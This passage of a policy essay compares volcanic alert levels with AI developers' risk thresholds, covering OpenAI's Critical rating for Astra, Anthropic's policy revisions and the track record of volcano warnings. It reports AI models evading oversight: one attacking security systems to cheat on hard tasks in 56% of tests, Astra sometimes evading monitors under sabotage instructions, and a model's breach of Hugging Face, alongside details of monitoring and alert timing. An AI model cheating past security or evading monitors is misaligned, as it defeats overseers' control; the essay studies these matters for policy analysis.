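| Cybersecurity | Do the same, and have safeguards against the model's own harmful behaviour before large-scale internal use. | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. |
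| AI self-improvement | Secure the model. | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. |

The entries for High are specific enough for staff to prepare, but those for Critical amount to an instruction to stop and work out what to do next. An emergency plan with only "halt" at its top level would be incomplete, though halting was a reasonable default when nobody knew what a Critical model would be like.

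### After the Critical rating

OpenAI had to fill that gap in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also dealing with a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by a different unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI took some of the measures that followed as much because of that breach as because of Astra's rating.

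OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at tasks. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale work continued. It also disconnected higher-risk work from the internet.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI said the new security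 standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later it declared Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, said the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI has said that safeguards for a Critical model must protect against both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

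OpenAI reported progress on both. In tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI adds separate classifiers and monitors accounts. Staff also built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model facing a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

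OpenAI did not halt all of Astra's development, but this doesn't clearly break its framework. Throughout August the Critical rating was only a possibility, and by the time OpenAI confirmed it, the company had already chosen safeguards it considered sufficient. It was as if an observatory had issued a Warning on the day the evacuation was complete. Acting before the confirmation was safer. But the framework had not defined what safeguards at the Critical level would have to achieve, so outsiders had no earlier standard for checking OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards were sufficient.

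### Anthropic's three columns

Anthropic's response to a threshold used to be stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI policy, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy has no such unconditional commitment. It has a table with three columns, which list the thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do itself, and what it recommends for the whole industry. In shortened form:

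| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. |
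| A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind. | Extend the protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection and response. | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded teams. |
| AI systems have enough access, trust and ability that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring. | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. |
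| AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. | Record and analyse all critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports with outside review. | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the AI systems themselves, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive. |

The middle column mostly names actions, while the right-hand column describes an argument that a developer should be able to make. Anthropic explains that a fixed list of controls for future models proved too rigid. A developer that has to make an argument can choose better protections as they become available. But Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, so it would like third parties to judge the arguments. Few people outside a company can tell whether its argument is strong, whereas a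 hiker can see whether a path is closed.

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the recommendations it makes to the whole industry on known weapons and sabotage. It makes no such statement about novel weapons. In November 2026 it told investors that it had reached the threshold for automated research. For that threshold, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot guarantee alone that such advanced AI will be safe.

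Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a rival offers an equally capable model without protections, an attacker can use that one instead, so Anthropic's safeguards avoid a smaller loss for the same cost. In the cost-loss rule, which Anthropic does not use, this means a smaller *L*. The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every company follows it, each can wait for the others.

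Anthropic tries to limit this problem with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the automated-research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. Neither commitment covers the case that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

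### Restraining the source

Evacuation moves people away from a volcano, whereas AI safeguards mostly restrict the model itself. The top level therefore means different things on the two scales. At a volcano, it usually means that people should be nowhere near. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days after rating it "Critical", the highest level in its framework. The release was compatible with the rating because the rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and the safeguards are supposed to keep most users from using those capabilities. But someone used to volcano alerts could easily take "Critical" to mean that the danger was at its peak, or take the release to mean that the rating was not serious.

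A developer can also respond faster than a town can. OpenAI paused some of its work with Astra on the day it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not have to persuade local officials or arrange transport, as an evacuation might require. Unlike a volcano, however, an AI model may work against the measures meant to restrain it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. These tests were deliberately hostile, and in other evaluations Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules.

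The developer also pays for the safeguards, although most of the harm they prevent would have fallen on other people. Its position is much like that of the tour companies at Whakaari, except that it also sets the level. Even a developer that judges the evidence honestly has a reason to require a higher probability of danger than the public would before it acts.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work by people defending networks. ChatGPT users may have to review an action before the model continues. For companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. Interruptions to legitimate work are false alarms, and if they are frequent, customers may push for looser settings or move to a competitor.

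### China's emergency-response system

A company's safeguards do not specify what hospitals, banks or governments should do if those safeguards fail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* addresses this gap by comparing company frameworks with the system China uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Chinese law splits emergency work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and recovering. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

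The paper finds that company frameworks fit the first two phases, because thresholds with safeguards attached are a form of preparedness and capability evaluations are a form of early warning. The researchers compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain such frameworks and test for catastrophic risks, since existing Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

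For the response phase, they suggest that developers cut off access to a dangerous model and report the incident, and that companies renting out computing power suspend the hardware a runaway system would need. Their example of a developer restricting a model is minor. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after a problem with the content. For recovery, they propose investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, and regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

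China's national standards committee for cybersecurity has adopted the four phases in guidelines for generative AI, with four grades of incident severity. China therefore has two scales that could apply to AI. The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines rank what a model could do, while the incident grades rank what has already gone wrong. Volcano scales often combine the two kinds of ranking, with unrest at the lower levels and eruptions at the upper ones. Separate scales avoid the ambiguity of Orange, but someone then has to decide when a warning about a model should put the emergency services on alert.

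The nearest AI equivalent to an observatory's telephone calls is a promise to inform the government. An earlier Anthropic policy committed the company to notifying a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, and Google DeepMind has said it will share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical level. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this duty is triggered by an incident rather than a threshold. An American observatory calls a list of agencies that have already helped write a plan for the volcano. Neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's includes a comparable plan for the hospitals and network operators that would have to cope if the safeguards failed.

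## How often have volcano alert levels given warning in time?

A response plan helps only if the alert comes before the eruption. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, compared the dates of alert level changes with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. For only 38 of these eruptions, the observatory had raised the level beforehand and kept it raised until the eruption began.

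### Two success rates from the same data

The researchers started with 291 eruptions in 17 countries. They dropped those with gaps in the records, those at volcanoes that did not yet have alert levels, and those at volcanoes that had been erupting continuously for more than ten years. For each remaining eruption, they traced the alert level from 30 days before the start until the end. Using a 60-day window did not change the results.

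| Category | What the observatory did | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Left the level unchanged before and during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | First raised the level after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | Raised the level but lowered it again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | Raised the level beforehand, but not to the highest step | 28 | 14% |
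| Timely | Raised the level in steps, so that it was suitably high at the start | 10 | 5% |

The paper's text gives 76 missed eruptions, but one of its charts gives 75, which makes the total 194.

A sixth category covers unrest without eruption, in which an observatory raises the alert level and later lowers it, and no eruption follows within 30 days. These episodes made up 33% of all alerts.

Winson and colleagues calculate two success rates. To find how many eruptions came with a suitable warning, they add "almost" and "timely" and get 19%. To find how many alerts suited the volcano's condition, they leave out the missed eruptions, for which there was no alert to judge, and count unrest without eruption as a success, because the volcano really was restless. A 33% share implies about 59 such episodes, so the calculation is

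(28 + 10 + 59) / (76 + 5 + 28 + 10 + 59) = 97 / 178 ≈ 55%.

Part of the rise from 19% to 55% comes from leaving out the 75 missed eruptions. Including them would lower the 55% to 38% (97 out of 253). The 55% is more useful for deciding whether to believe an alert, while the 19% is more useful to someone living near a quiet volcano who wants to know whether an eruption would come with a warning.

### What counts as a success

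Even 19% is generous, because most of those cases are "almost" cases. In many of them, the observatory had raised the level above normal but no further. Mauna Loa would probably fall into this group, since it was at Advisory when it erupted in 2022. The figures also measure only when the level changed, not whether anyone was safer as a result. Whakaari in 2019 would count as a success because GNS Science had raised the level three weeks before the eruption, even though 22 people died.

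In other ways the test is harsh, because it includes many small eruptions. The researchers graded eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. At the higher values, each step means roughly ten times as much erupted material. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were VEI 2 or lower. Some of the smallest were puffs of ash or steam explosions, like the one at Mayon in the Philippines in May 2013. These may give no detectable signal beforehand, so an observatory that misses one has not necessarily made a mistake.

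Steam explosions could also have distorted the dates, because the eruption catalogue often treats an early steam explosion as the start, while alert levels are more likely to follow the rise of magma. To check this, Winson and colleagues re-dated the 40 larger eruptions to the first clear sign of magma, and only one changed category.

Unrest that no observatory flagged and that died down without an eruption appears in neither the list of alerts nor the list of eruptions. Nobody can therefore say what share of all unrest received a suitable alert level.

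### Larger eruptions, closed vents and better instruments

Observatories issued suitable alerts more often before larger eruptions. They did so for about 30% of eruptions at VEI 3 or above, which implies roughly 17% for smaller ones. A large eruption usually follows longer and stronger unrest, so scientists have more time to raise the level in steps. Only six eruptions reached VEI 4 or above, too few to draw conclusions about the very largest.

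Observatories issued suitable alerts before 29% of eruptions at closed-vent volcanoes and 15% at open-vent ones. A closed-vent volcano may be dormant for decades or centuries, and rising magma has to break through rock or clear a blocked passage, which produces earthquakes. An open-vent volcano often releases gas continuously and can erupt with little notice. Unrest without eruption also made up a larger share of alerts at closed vents (42%, compared with 28%), perhaps because magma often rises part of the way several times before it reaches the surface.

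Better instruments helped, but a basic network seems to have added almost nothing. At volcanoes with a basic network, which includes one or two seismometers within 10 kilometres, 14% of eruptions had a suitable alert. Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, reported from the same data that the figure was also 14% at volcanoes with little or no monitoring on the ground. At volcanoes with a good network, which has three or four seismometers nearby as well as GPS and gas measurements, it was 43%.

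The figures for instruments are less reliable than those for eruption size. Winson and colleagues could not trace how each monitoring network had grown, so they used the most recent information for every eruption. A 1995 eruption would therefore count as well monitored even if the volcano got its instruments in 2005. Only four volcanoes had research-grade networks, which is too few to tell whether still more instruments would help.

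The number of people nearby may matter too. In one populous country that the researchers do not name, about 21% of alerts were suitable at volcanoes with fewer than a million people within 30 kilometres, compared with 45% at volcanoes with more. This fits Fearnley's finding that scientists consider risk when they set a level, although the worldwide data showed no significant link with population.

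### The case for raising levels more freely

Because 151 alerts were missed or late and only five were premature, Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories should raise levels more readily, while there is still considerable scientific uncertainty. They suspect that some scientists wait for clear evidence because they fear alarming the public or driving away tourists. The share of suitable alerts generally improved after 2003, and from 2005 observatories issued at least as many alerts as there were eruptions.

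This advice probably points in the right direction, but the comparison exaggerates the case for it. In each of the five premature alerts, the volcano did erupt after the observatory had lowered the level, so these were not false alarms. The closest thing to a false alarm is unrest without an eruption, which happened about 59 times. A volcanologist can reasonably call an alert in such a case correct, though a hotel owner who lost a season's bookings because of it may disagree.

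The advice is therefore strongest where a higher level causes little disruption, as in New Zealand, and weaker where it closes a mountain, as in Japan. Winson and colleagues partly accept this, since they invite each country to weigh the drawbacks of extra alerts against the benefit of better warnings.

### Newer counts from Alaska and Japan

Cameron and colleagues examined 53 eruptions in Alaska between 1989 and 2017 and classified each volcano by its seismic network at the time. The observatory issued a formal warning before 7 of the 21 eruptions at monitored volcanoes and before 2 of the 32 at unmonitored ones. This is clearer evidence that instruments help, although the standard was lenient because even a move to Yellow counted as a warning.

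The observatory forecast all four of the larger eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years, with between 18 hours and 130 days of notice. At monitored volcanoes that erupted more often, it forecast only 3 of 16 eruptions. Okmok had a dense monitoring network when it produced a VEI 4 eruption in 2008, but the earthquakes that gave clear warning lasted less than two hours.

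A late alert can still be useful in Alaska because most eruptions there mainly endanger aircraft, which can change course. Over the last ten years of the study, when a monitored volcano erupted without a forecast, the observatory took about six hours on average to report the eruption. It is not known to have missed an eruption entirely since 2002.

The Alaska study also examined 31 cases in which a monitored volcano first went from Green to Yellow. Six of these changes came before an eruption, 8 came after one had started, and 17 were followed by no confirmed eruption. Cameron and colleagues do not regard those 17 as failures, because Yellow indicates unrest, which may not lead to an eruption. They count only one false alarm, at Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory raised the alert to Red and said a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours.

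Japan provides an example of raising alert levels freely. After the Ontake disaster of 2014, the Japan Meteorological Agency reviewed its criteria for every volcano and began publishing them. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, describe a hypothetical volcano whose busiest days before three past eruptions had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency would raise the level at 30 earthquakes a day, even if the volcano had once had 40 in a day without erupting.

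Takagi and Yamasato looked at 69 periods of unrest between December 2007 and March 2025. The agency issued a warning in 59 of them, and an eruption followed in 14. In the other 10 periods, the volcano erupted without a warning. About three-quarters of the warnings were therefore not followed by an eruption. Some of the periods predate the review and so do not reflect the new criteria.

Takagi and Yamasato summarize such a record with the threat score, a measure from weather forecasting. It is the number of successful warnings divided by the total of successful warnings, warnings without an eruption, and eruptions without a warning. Japan's score is 0.20. Winson and colleagues found 19%, but their figure leaves out warnings without an eruption, so the two numbers measure different things, although Takagi and Yamasato call them consistent. The table below applies the same formulas to all three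 sets of counts.

| | 11 countries, 1990–2013 | Alaska, 1989–2017 | Japan, 2007–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruptions with a warning beforehand | 38 of 194 (just under 20%) | 9 of 53 (17%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Alerts without an eruption | about 59 | 24 | 45 |
| Threat score | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Japan's agency warned of a much larger share of eruptions, but part of the difference comes from how the studies count. The other two studies count eruptions individually, while Takagi and Yamasato treat a whole period of unrest as one case and look only at the step up from level 1. Takagi (2025), in *Issue of volcanic warning, eruption occurrence and volcanic activity evaluation in Japan*, argues that this step is harder and more important to get right than a warning during a continuing eruption.

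A new worldwide count should now be easier to make because *VALID*, a database from the international association of volcanologists (IAVCEI), covers 92 alert systems in 32 countries and was designed to track changes in alert level. It does not yet include a success rate.

### Why Mount St. Helens was different

The warning record at Mount St. Helens in the 1980s looks unusually good. Fearnley and Beaven give a figure of 19 accurate warnings for 21 explosions up to 1986, but they take it from a report published in 1983, which cannot have covered the last three years. "Explosions" is also a loose term, because most of the events were episodes in which lava pushed out and enlarged the dome. USGS counts 17 of these dome-building episodes, along with hundreds of small explosions of gas and steam.

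Other accounts broadly agree. *Forecasts and predictions of eruptive activity at Mount St. Helens, USA* (Swanson, Casadevall and colleagues, 1985) reports that scientists predicted all but two of the outpourings of lava between June 1980 and the end of 1984. USGS's *Scientists' Challenge and Opportunity* reports that they missed only one event, which was small.

The notices for one eruption in 1982 show how precise the forecasts were. On 30 July the scientists said an eruption would probably begin within three weeks. They shortened the window to four days on 16 August and to 24 hours on 17 August. Lava broke through the top of the dome on the morning of 18 August.

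This precision depended on the volcano's regular behaviour. Earthquakes increased and the ground deformed faster before each episode. The forecasts also improved with practice. *Predicting eruptions at Mount St. Helens, June 1980 through December 1982* (Swanson, Casadevall and colleagues, 1983) reports that the last seven eruptions in that period were forecast between three days and three weeks ahead.

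Swanson and colleagues list two outpourings that the method missed, both of which came after explosions had blown away a substantial part of the dome. With less weight holding it down, the magma rose without the usual signs. USGS also points out that no large explosive eruption had tested the scientists' skill. Before the great eruption of May 1980, they had measured the bulge growing on the volcano's north side and discussed whether it might collapse, but they could not say whether or when it would.

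Frequent eruptions don't guarantee good forecasts either. Pavlof, in Alaska, had seven eruptions during the period studied by Cameron and colleagues, and the observatory did not forecast the start of any of them. Magma appears to rise quickly through Pavlof's open passage without putting much pressure on the surrounding rock. Winson and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how often a volcano had erupted and how often its alerts were suitable. At Mount St. Helens, by contrast, scientists had both a repeating pattern and a signal they could measure days ahead.

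Sometimes a failure helps scientists find such a signal. Asama, in central Japan, had two small eruptions in August 2019 without its usual warning signs, the first while the alert level was still at 1. Researchers later found in the records that one type of shallow earthquake had become rarer and another more common about a week before each eruption. The agency added this pattern to its criteria in 2024. Under the new criteria, it could have raised the level 75 hours before the first eruption. Researchers chose the cut-offs by trial and error to fit those two eruptions, so only future eruptions can show whether the cut-offs work.

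### The missing record for AI thresholds

All these success rates come from comparing a list of alerts with a list of eruptions. AI developers have announced when they judged that a model had reached a threshold, or might have. There is no comparable list of outcomes to check those judgments against, because the thresholds concern catastrophes that have not yet happened.

Nobody has observed an eruption at about half of the Japanese volcanoes that have alert levels. For some of these, the Japan Meteorological Agency uses criteria from a similar volcano. For example, it sets the levels at Midagahara and Nikko-Shirane using observations from Ontake. AI developers can't do the same because there has been no comparable AI catastrophe to draw criteria from.

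Waiting for more data would not fully solve the problem, because AI safeguards affect the outcome being recorded, whereas an alert level has no effect on the volcano. If officials evacuate a town and the volcano then erupts, the eruption shows that the warning was right, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. If nobody ever makes a weapon with the model's help, that will not show whether the safeguards were needed. The model may never have been able to give much help, the safeguards may have stopped people who tried, or nobody may have tried.

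If someone sorted AI decisions into the volcano categories, nearly every activation would count as unrest without eruption. The success rate would depend almost entirely on whether the scorer treated those cases as correct alerts or false alarms. Missed cases would also be hard to find, since investigators would have to trace an attack back to a particular model. Developers therefore cannot simply adopt the advice to raise levels more freely, because Winson and colleagues could support it with 151 missed or late alerts and nobody has an equivalent number for AI.

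Parts of the process can still be scored, though this is an inference from the volcano studies. Testers can switch off a model's safeguards in a closed environment and see what it can do, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's Astra models. This tests the judgment of the model's ability, but not whether anyone would have used the model to cause harm. Google DeepMind could publish how often a model that passed an alert threshold was followed by one that reached the critical level, and how long that took. OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August 2026 would count as a success on this measure, because the company confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

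Forecasts about tests can also be checked, and two of those described earlier were badly wrong. Novices with AI models did worse in the biology trial than forecasters expected, and a model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network sooner than the institute expected. Making all thresholds stricter, or all of them looser, would have corrected only one of these errors.

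## When and how does a level come down?

If observatories raise alert levels more readily, as Winson and colleagues advise, they will also have to lower them more often, usually with no eruption to show that the danger has passed. Lowering a level is a harder decision than raising one. A volcano that goes quiet may have finished, or it may be pausing before an eruption, and instruments often cannot distinguish the two. While the scientists wait, evacuees want to go home, and hotels and farms lose money every day. But an observatory is easier to blame for lowering a level before an eruption than for keeping it up too long, because the error can be traced to a specific decision and the people who made it, while the losses from waiting are spread across thousands of people.

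### A second meaning on the way down

On the American scales, Advisory also covers a volcano that is calming down but has not yet returned to its background state. The Alaska Volcano Observatory's definitions allow a return to Normal from a higher level only when activity has "ceased" and the volcano is back in that state. The aviation colours Yellow and Green have the same wording.

Suppose a volcano normally has 5 earthquakes a day, had 500 a day at its worst, and now has 50. The rate is a tenth of its peak but still ten times normal. The observatory can lower the alert level to Advisory to acknowledge the improvement without giving an all-clear.

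The upper levels have no such clause. To lower a volcano from Warning to Watch, scientists must judge that unrest is still heightened or that an eruption with limited hazards is continuing. If neither is true, the volcano drops directly to Advisory under the definitions.

Advisory is ambiguous because it can describe a volcano that is becoming more active or one that is becoming less active. A resident who sees only the word has to check the previous level or read the notice issued with the change to find out which. Even Normal may not last. Mauna Loa went back to Advisory a year after returning to Normal.

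### Agung, 2017

Mount Agung, on the Indonesian island of Bali, became restless in 2017. Its last eruption before then, in 1963, had killed more than 1,000 people. In *The 2017–19 activity at Mount Agung in Bali (Indonesia)*, Syahbana, Kasbani and colleagues (2019) describe what happened next from the observatory's perspective. Many of them work for Indonesia's volcano agency, the Center for Volcanology and Geological Hazard Mitigation (CVGHM), which sets the country's alert levels on a scale from 1 to 4. Dates in the table are in local time. Where the table shows two distances, the larger applied in the most exposed directions.

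| Date | Level | Distance people had to keep from the summit | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2017 | 2 | 3 km | Heat and steam in the crater, more earthquakes |
| 18 September | 3 | 6 or 7.5 km | Rapidly increasing earthquakes, some strong enough to feel |
| 22 September | 4 | 9 or 12 km | More than 800 earthquakes in a day |
| 29 October | 3 | 6 or 7.5 km | Fewer earthquakes, and a month of evacuation |
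| 27 November | 4 | 8 or 10 km | Explosions and lava |
| 4 January 2018 | 4 | 6 km | Fewer explosions |
| 10 February | 3 | 4 km | Fewer explosions and earthquakes, less gas and heat |

The agency raised the level three times in eight days, and the evacuation was chaotic. Officials had planned for about 70,000 evacuees from 27 villages, but more than 70,000 others fled from villages outside the exclusion zone. Many of them remembered the 1963 eruption or believed false reports that another was imminent. People sat in traffic for tens of hours, and some sold their livestock at a loss.

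The volcano did not erupt as expected. *Dyke intrusion between neighbouring arc volcanoes responsible for 2017 pre-eruptive seismic swarm* (Albino, Biggs and Syahbana, 2019) reports that instruments near the volcano recorded more than 700 earthquakes a day for four weeks. More and more people concluded that the volcanologists had made a mistake. CVGHM came under considerable pressure to lower the level, and *When the gods are angry* (Gertisser, Deegan and colleagues, 2018) describes growing pressure from people on the slopes to return to the exclusion zone.

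On 20 October the number of earthquakes dropped sharply. Nine days later CVGHM lowered the alert level to 3. Syahbana and colleagues attribute the decision to the drop in earthquakes and the length of the evacuation. Indonesian alert levels are allowed to reflect effects on people, such as a long evacuation, as well as the state of the volcano. But a resident who heard only that the level had come down could not know how much of the change was due to the volcano.

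The danger had not fallen far. Using event trees, the scientists put the chance of an eruption within the next two weeks at 70% on 23 September, 60% on 2 October, 50% on 17 October and 40% on 15 November. The last two estimates had an uncertainty of 20 percentage points either way. But Gertisser and colleagues write that the probability of an eruption at the end of October was considered minimal. The event trees are the better evidence because the forecasters themselves published them, although none dates from the week the level was lowered.

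These estimates also help explain why a smaller exclusion zone could seem reasonable when an eruption was as likely as not. On 17 October, the scientists thought that if Agung erupted, there was a 30% chance the eruption would be VEI 3 or above. The chance of an eruption that large within two weeks was therefore 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. They had based the wide zone largely on a VEI 3 eruption, and smaller ones were much more likely.

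After CVGHM lowered the level, the signs slowly got worse. Earthquakes had begun to move closer to the summit, and on 8 November people up to 60 km away felt the largest of the crisis, at magnitude 4.9. Four days later the instruments picked up the first clear tremor, a continuous vibration that often accompanies moving magma. The level stayed at 3. On the morning of 21 November a drone successfully measured the volcano's gases for the first time and found a large excess of carbon dioxide. Agung erupted about nine hours later. CVGHM did not return to level 4 until 27 November, two days after the larger explosions began.

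Such cases are rare; Winson and colleagues counted only five premature alerts. The lowering at Agung led some people who had gone home to believe the volcano would not erupt, and they then had to return to the shelters. At level 3, people still had to stay at least 6 km from the summit. The lava stayed inside the crater, filling about a third of it, although mudflows ran down valleys far beyond the zone. Syahbana and colleagues regard the response as a success overall. Luck also played a part, since flows of hot gas and rock in 1963 had travelled between 10.5 and 14 km, well past the reduced limit.

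CVGHM lowered the level more gradually the second time. It first shrank the exclusion zone while keeping the volcano at level 4, then lowered the level five weeks later. By then explosions, earthquakes, gas and heat had all declined. The scientists had also reduced their estimate of the chance that the eruption would intensify within two weeks, from 55% on 11 December to 20% on 24 January. On 2 July 2018 an explosion threw glowing rock 2 to 3 km from the crater, which was within the 4 km exclusion zone, but thousands of people living outside the zone still fled.

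The February decision therefore rested on several kinds of measurement that agreed, while the October one rested mostly on earthquake counts. The February decision was also easier because the type of eruption was already clear.

In Indonesia, lowering the alert level can also reduce funding for measures such as evacuation camps, because national and regional governments tie that funding to the level. Syahbana and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining these resources below level 4 among the main problems of the crisis. People who go home after the level is lowered may need the same camps a month later.

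### Quito's yellow alert

The level at Agung came down after five weeks, but an alert in Quito, the capital of Ecuador, lasted more than a year. The authorities declared a yellow alert there on 1 October 1998, after several weeks of unusual activity at Guagua Pichincha, a volcano 13 km west of the city. Metzger, D'Ercole and Sierra, in *Enjeux et incertitudes dans la gestion du risque volcanique*, call the decision unprecedented in the city's history. They also note that managing a volcano usually takes a long time and involves several alert levels and great uncertainty.

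About 1.5 million people lived with that uncertainty. The volcano's largest explosion up to then came on the afternoon of 5 October 1999, a year and four days after the declaration. *Guagua Pichincha Special Coverage*, a page from the American satellite-image service Operational Significant Event Imagery, reports that the explosion dropped large amounts of ash on the city and that the volcano erupted again two days later. The International Strategy for Disaster Reduction, a United Nations programme, reported that the authorities raised the alert to orange for several days and then returned it to yellow. The airport closed for five days, more people complained of breathing problems, and the ash affected crops and cattle.

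The explosions continued. ReliefWeb (1999) reported that by late November the volcano had shut the airport six times since September, and another explosion had just closed the city's schools.

Yellow had to cover both the year of waiting and the lulls between explosions. A return to green in the summer of 1999 would have put Quito at the lowest level shortly before its worst ashfall in centuries, although people tired of the alert might have thought it sensible. Keeping the alert in force correctly reflected the danger from the volcano, but it did little to help people decide when to act, because few households or businesses can stay ready for an emergency for a whole year.

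### Long Valley's waiting periods

An observatory can reduce some of the pressure of deciding when to lower a level by writing rules in advance. *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera* (Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues, 2002) set out such rules for the area around Mammoth Lakes in California. The plan used its own four colours, in which Yellow meant intense unrest, Orange meant that an eruption was likely within hours or days, and Red meant that one was under way. Each of its "standdown" rules set a minimum wait after activity fell below the criteria for a colour.

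| Colour | Minimum wait | Next colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 day | Orange |
| Orange | 7 days | Yellow |
| Yellow | 14 days | Green |

The waits could overlap. If activity dropped below the criteria for both Orange and Yellow on 1 March and stayed there, the volcano would go to Yellow on 8 March and to Green on 15 March.

Hill and colleagues explain the waits. At many volcanoes, unrest stops just before an eruption, commonly for a few hours to a few days, and a week at Orange would outlast most of these pauses. Two weeks of intensive fieldwork would also save the cost of sending staff and equipment back if the activity resumed. The one-day wait at Red was meant to keep the colour from changing back and forth during an eruption that stopped and started.

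At Long Valley, the colour dropped automatically when the wait ended unless the scientist in charge explicitly extended it. Under most systems, somebody has to decide to lower the level and then answer for that decision. The automatic drop spared the town an alert that lingered only because nobody dared to end it, and the scientist could still extend the alert if the rule did not fit the volcano.

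Agung shows the limits of requiring a fixed wait before lowering an alert level. Its earthquake rate dropped 32 days before the eruption. A seven-day wait would have allowed the October lowering, and a 14-day wait would have postponed it only to 3 November, 18 days before the eruption. A wait long enough to last until the Agung eruption would keep evacuees in shelters for a month after every episode of unrest that ended without one.

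The Long Valley rules also had very little testing. By early 2002 the caldera had never reached Orange, and the only two episodes since 1980 that would have qualified for Yellow happened before the colours existed. The national scale replaced the local colours in 2006, and its definitions contain no waiting periods.

### What can come down for an AI model

A volcano can go quiet, but a released AI model keeps its abilities, and users often find ways to extend them. When a developer relaxes its treatment of a model, it has usually changed the definition of the threshold, its estimate of the risk, or the response it requires of itself. Any of these changes can be justified. A developer may discover that a threshold was in the wrong place, much as volcanologists may learn that steam they once found alarming is normal for a particular crater. But volcanologists can support the change with observations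 of the crater, while a developer often has only its own reasoning to offer.

Anthropic's revisions are a good test case because the company publishes a list of them with its reasons. The main ones that relaxed or narrowed something are these:

| Date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication require ASL-3 safeguards. | They require more testing and faster preparation. |
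| May 2025 | ASL-3 security does not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. | It does not have to stop any sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic will not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. | Anthropic plans certain measures of its own and recommends stronger ones to the whole industry. |
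| By May 2026 | The upper weapons threshold is about help for state programmes and is expected to require ASL-4. | It is about replacing rare experts and requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3. |
| July 2026 | It is unclear whether AI that speeds up research counts if overall progress stays steady. | It does not count. |

### A checkpoint and an exclusion

The 2024 change looks most like the correction of an error. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint", a level of ability that leads to further investigation. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, a model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The company aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.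 The 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI research, which is more clearly connected to a way AI could get out of control. The case for calling the change a correction still depends on Anthropic's judgment of what early autonomy can lead to.

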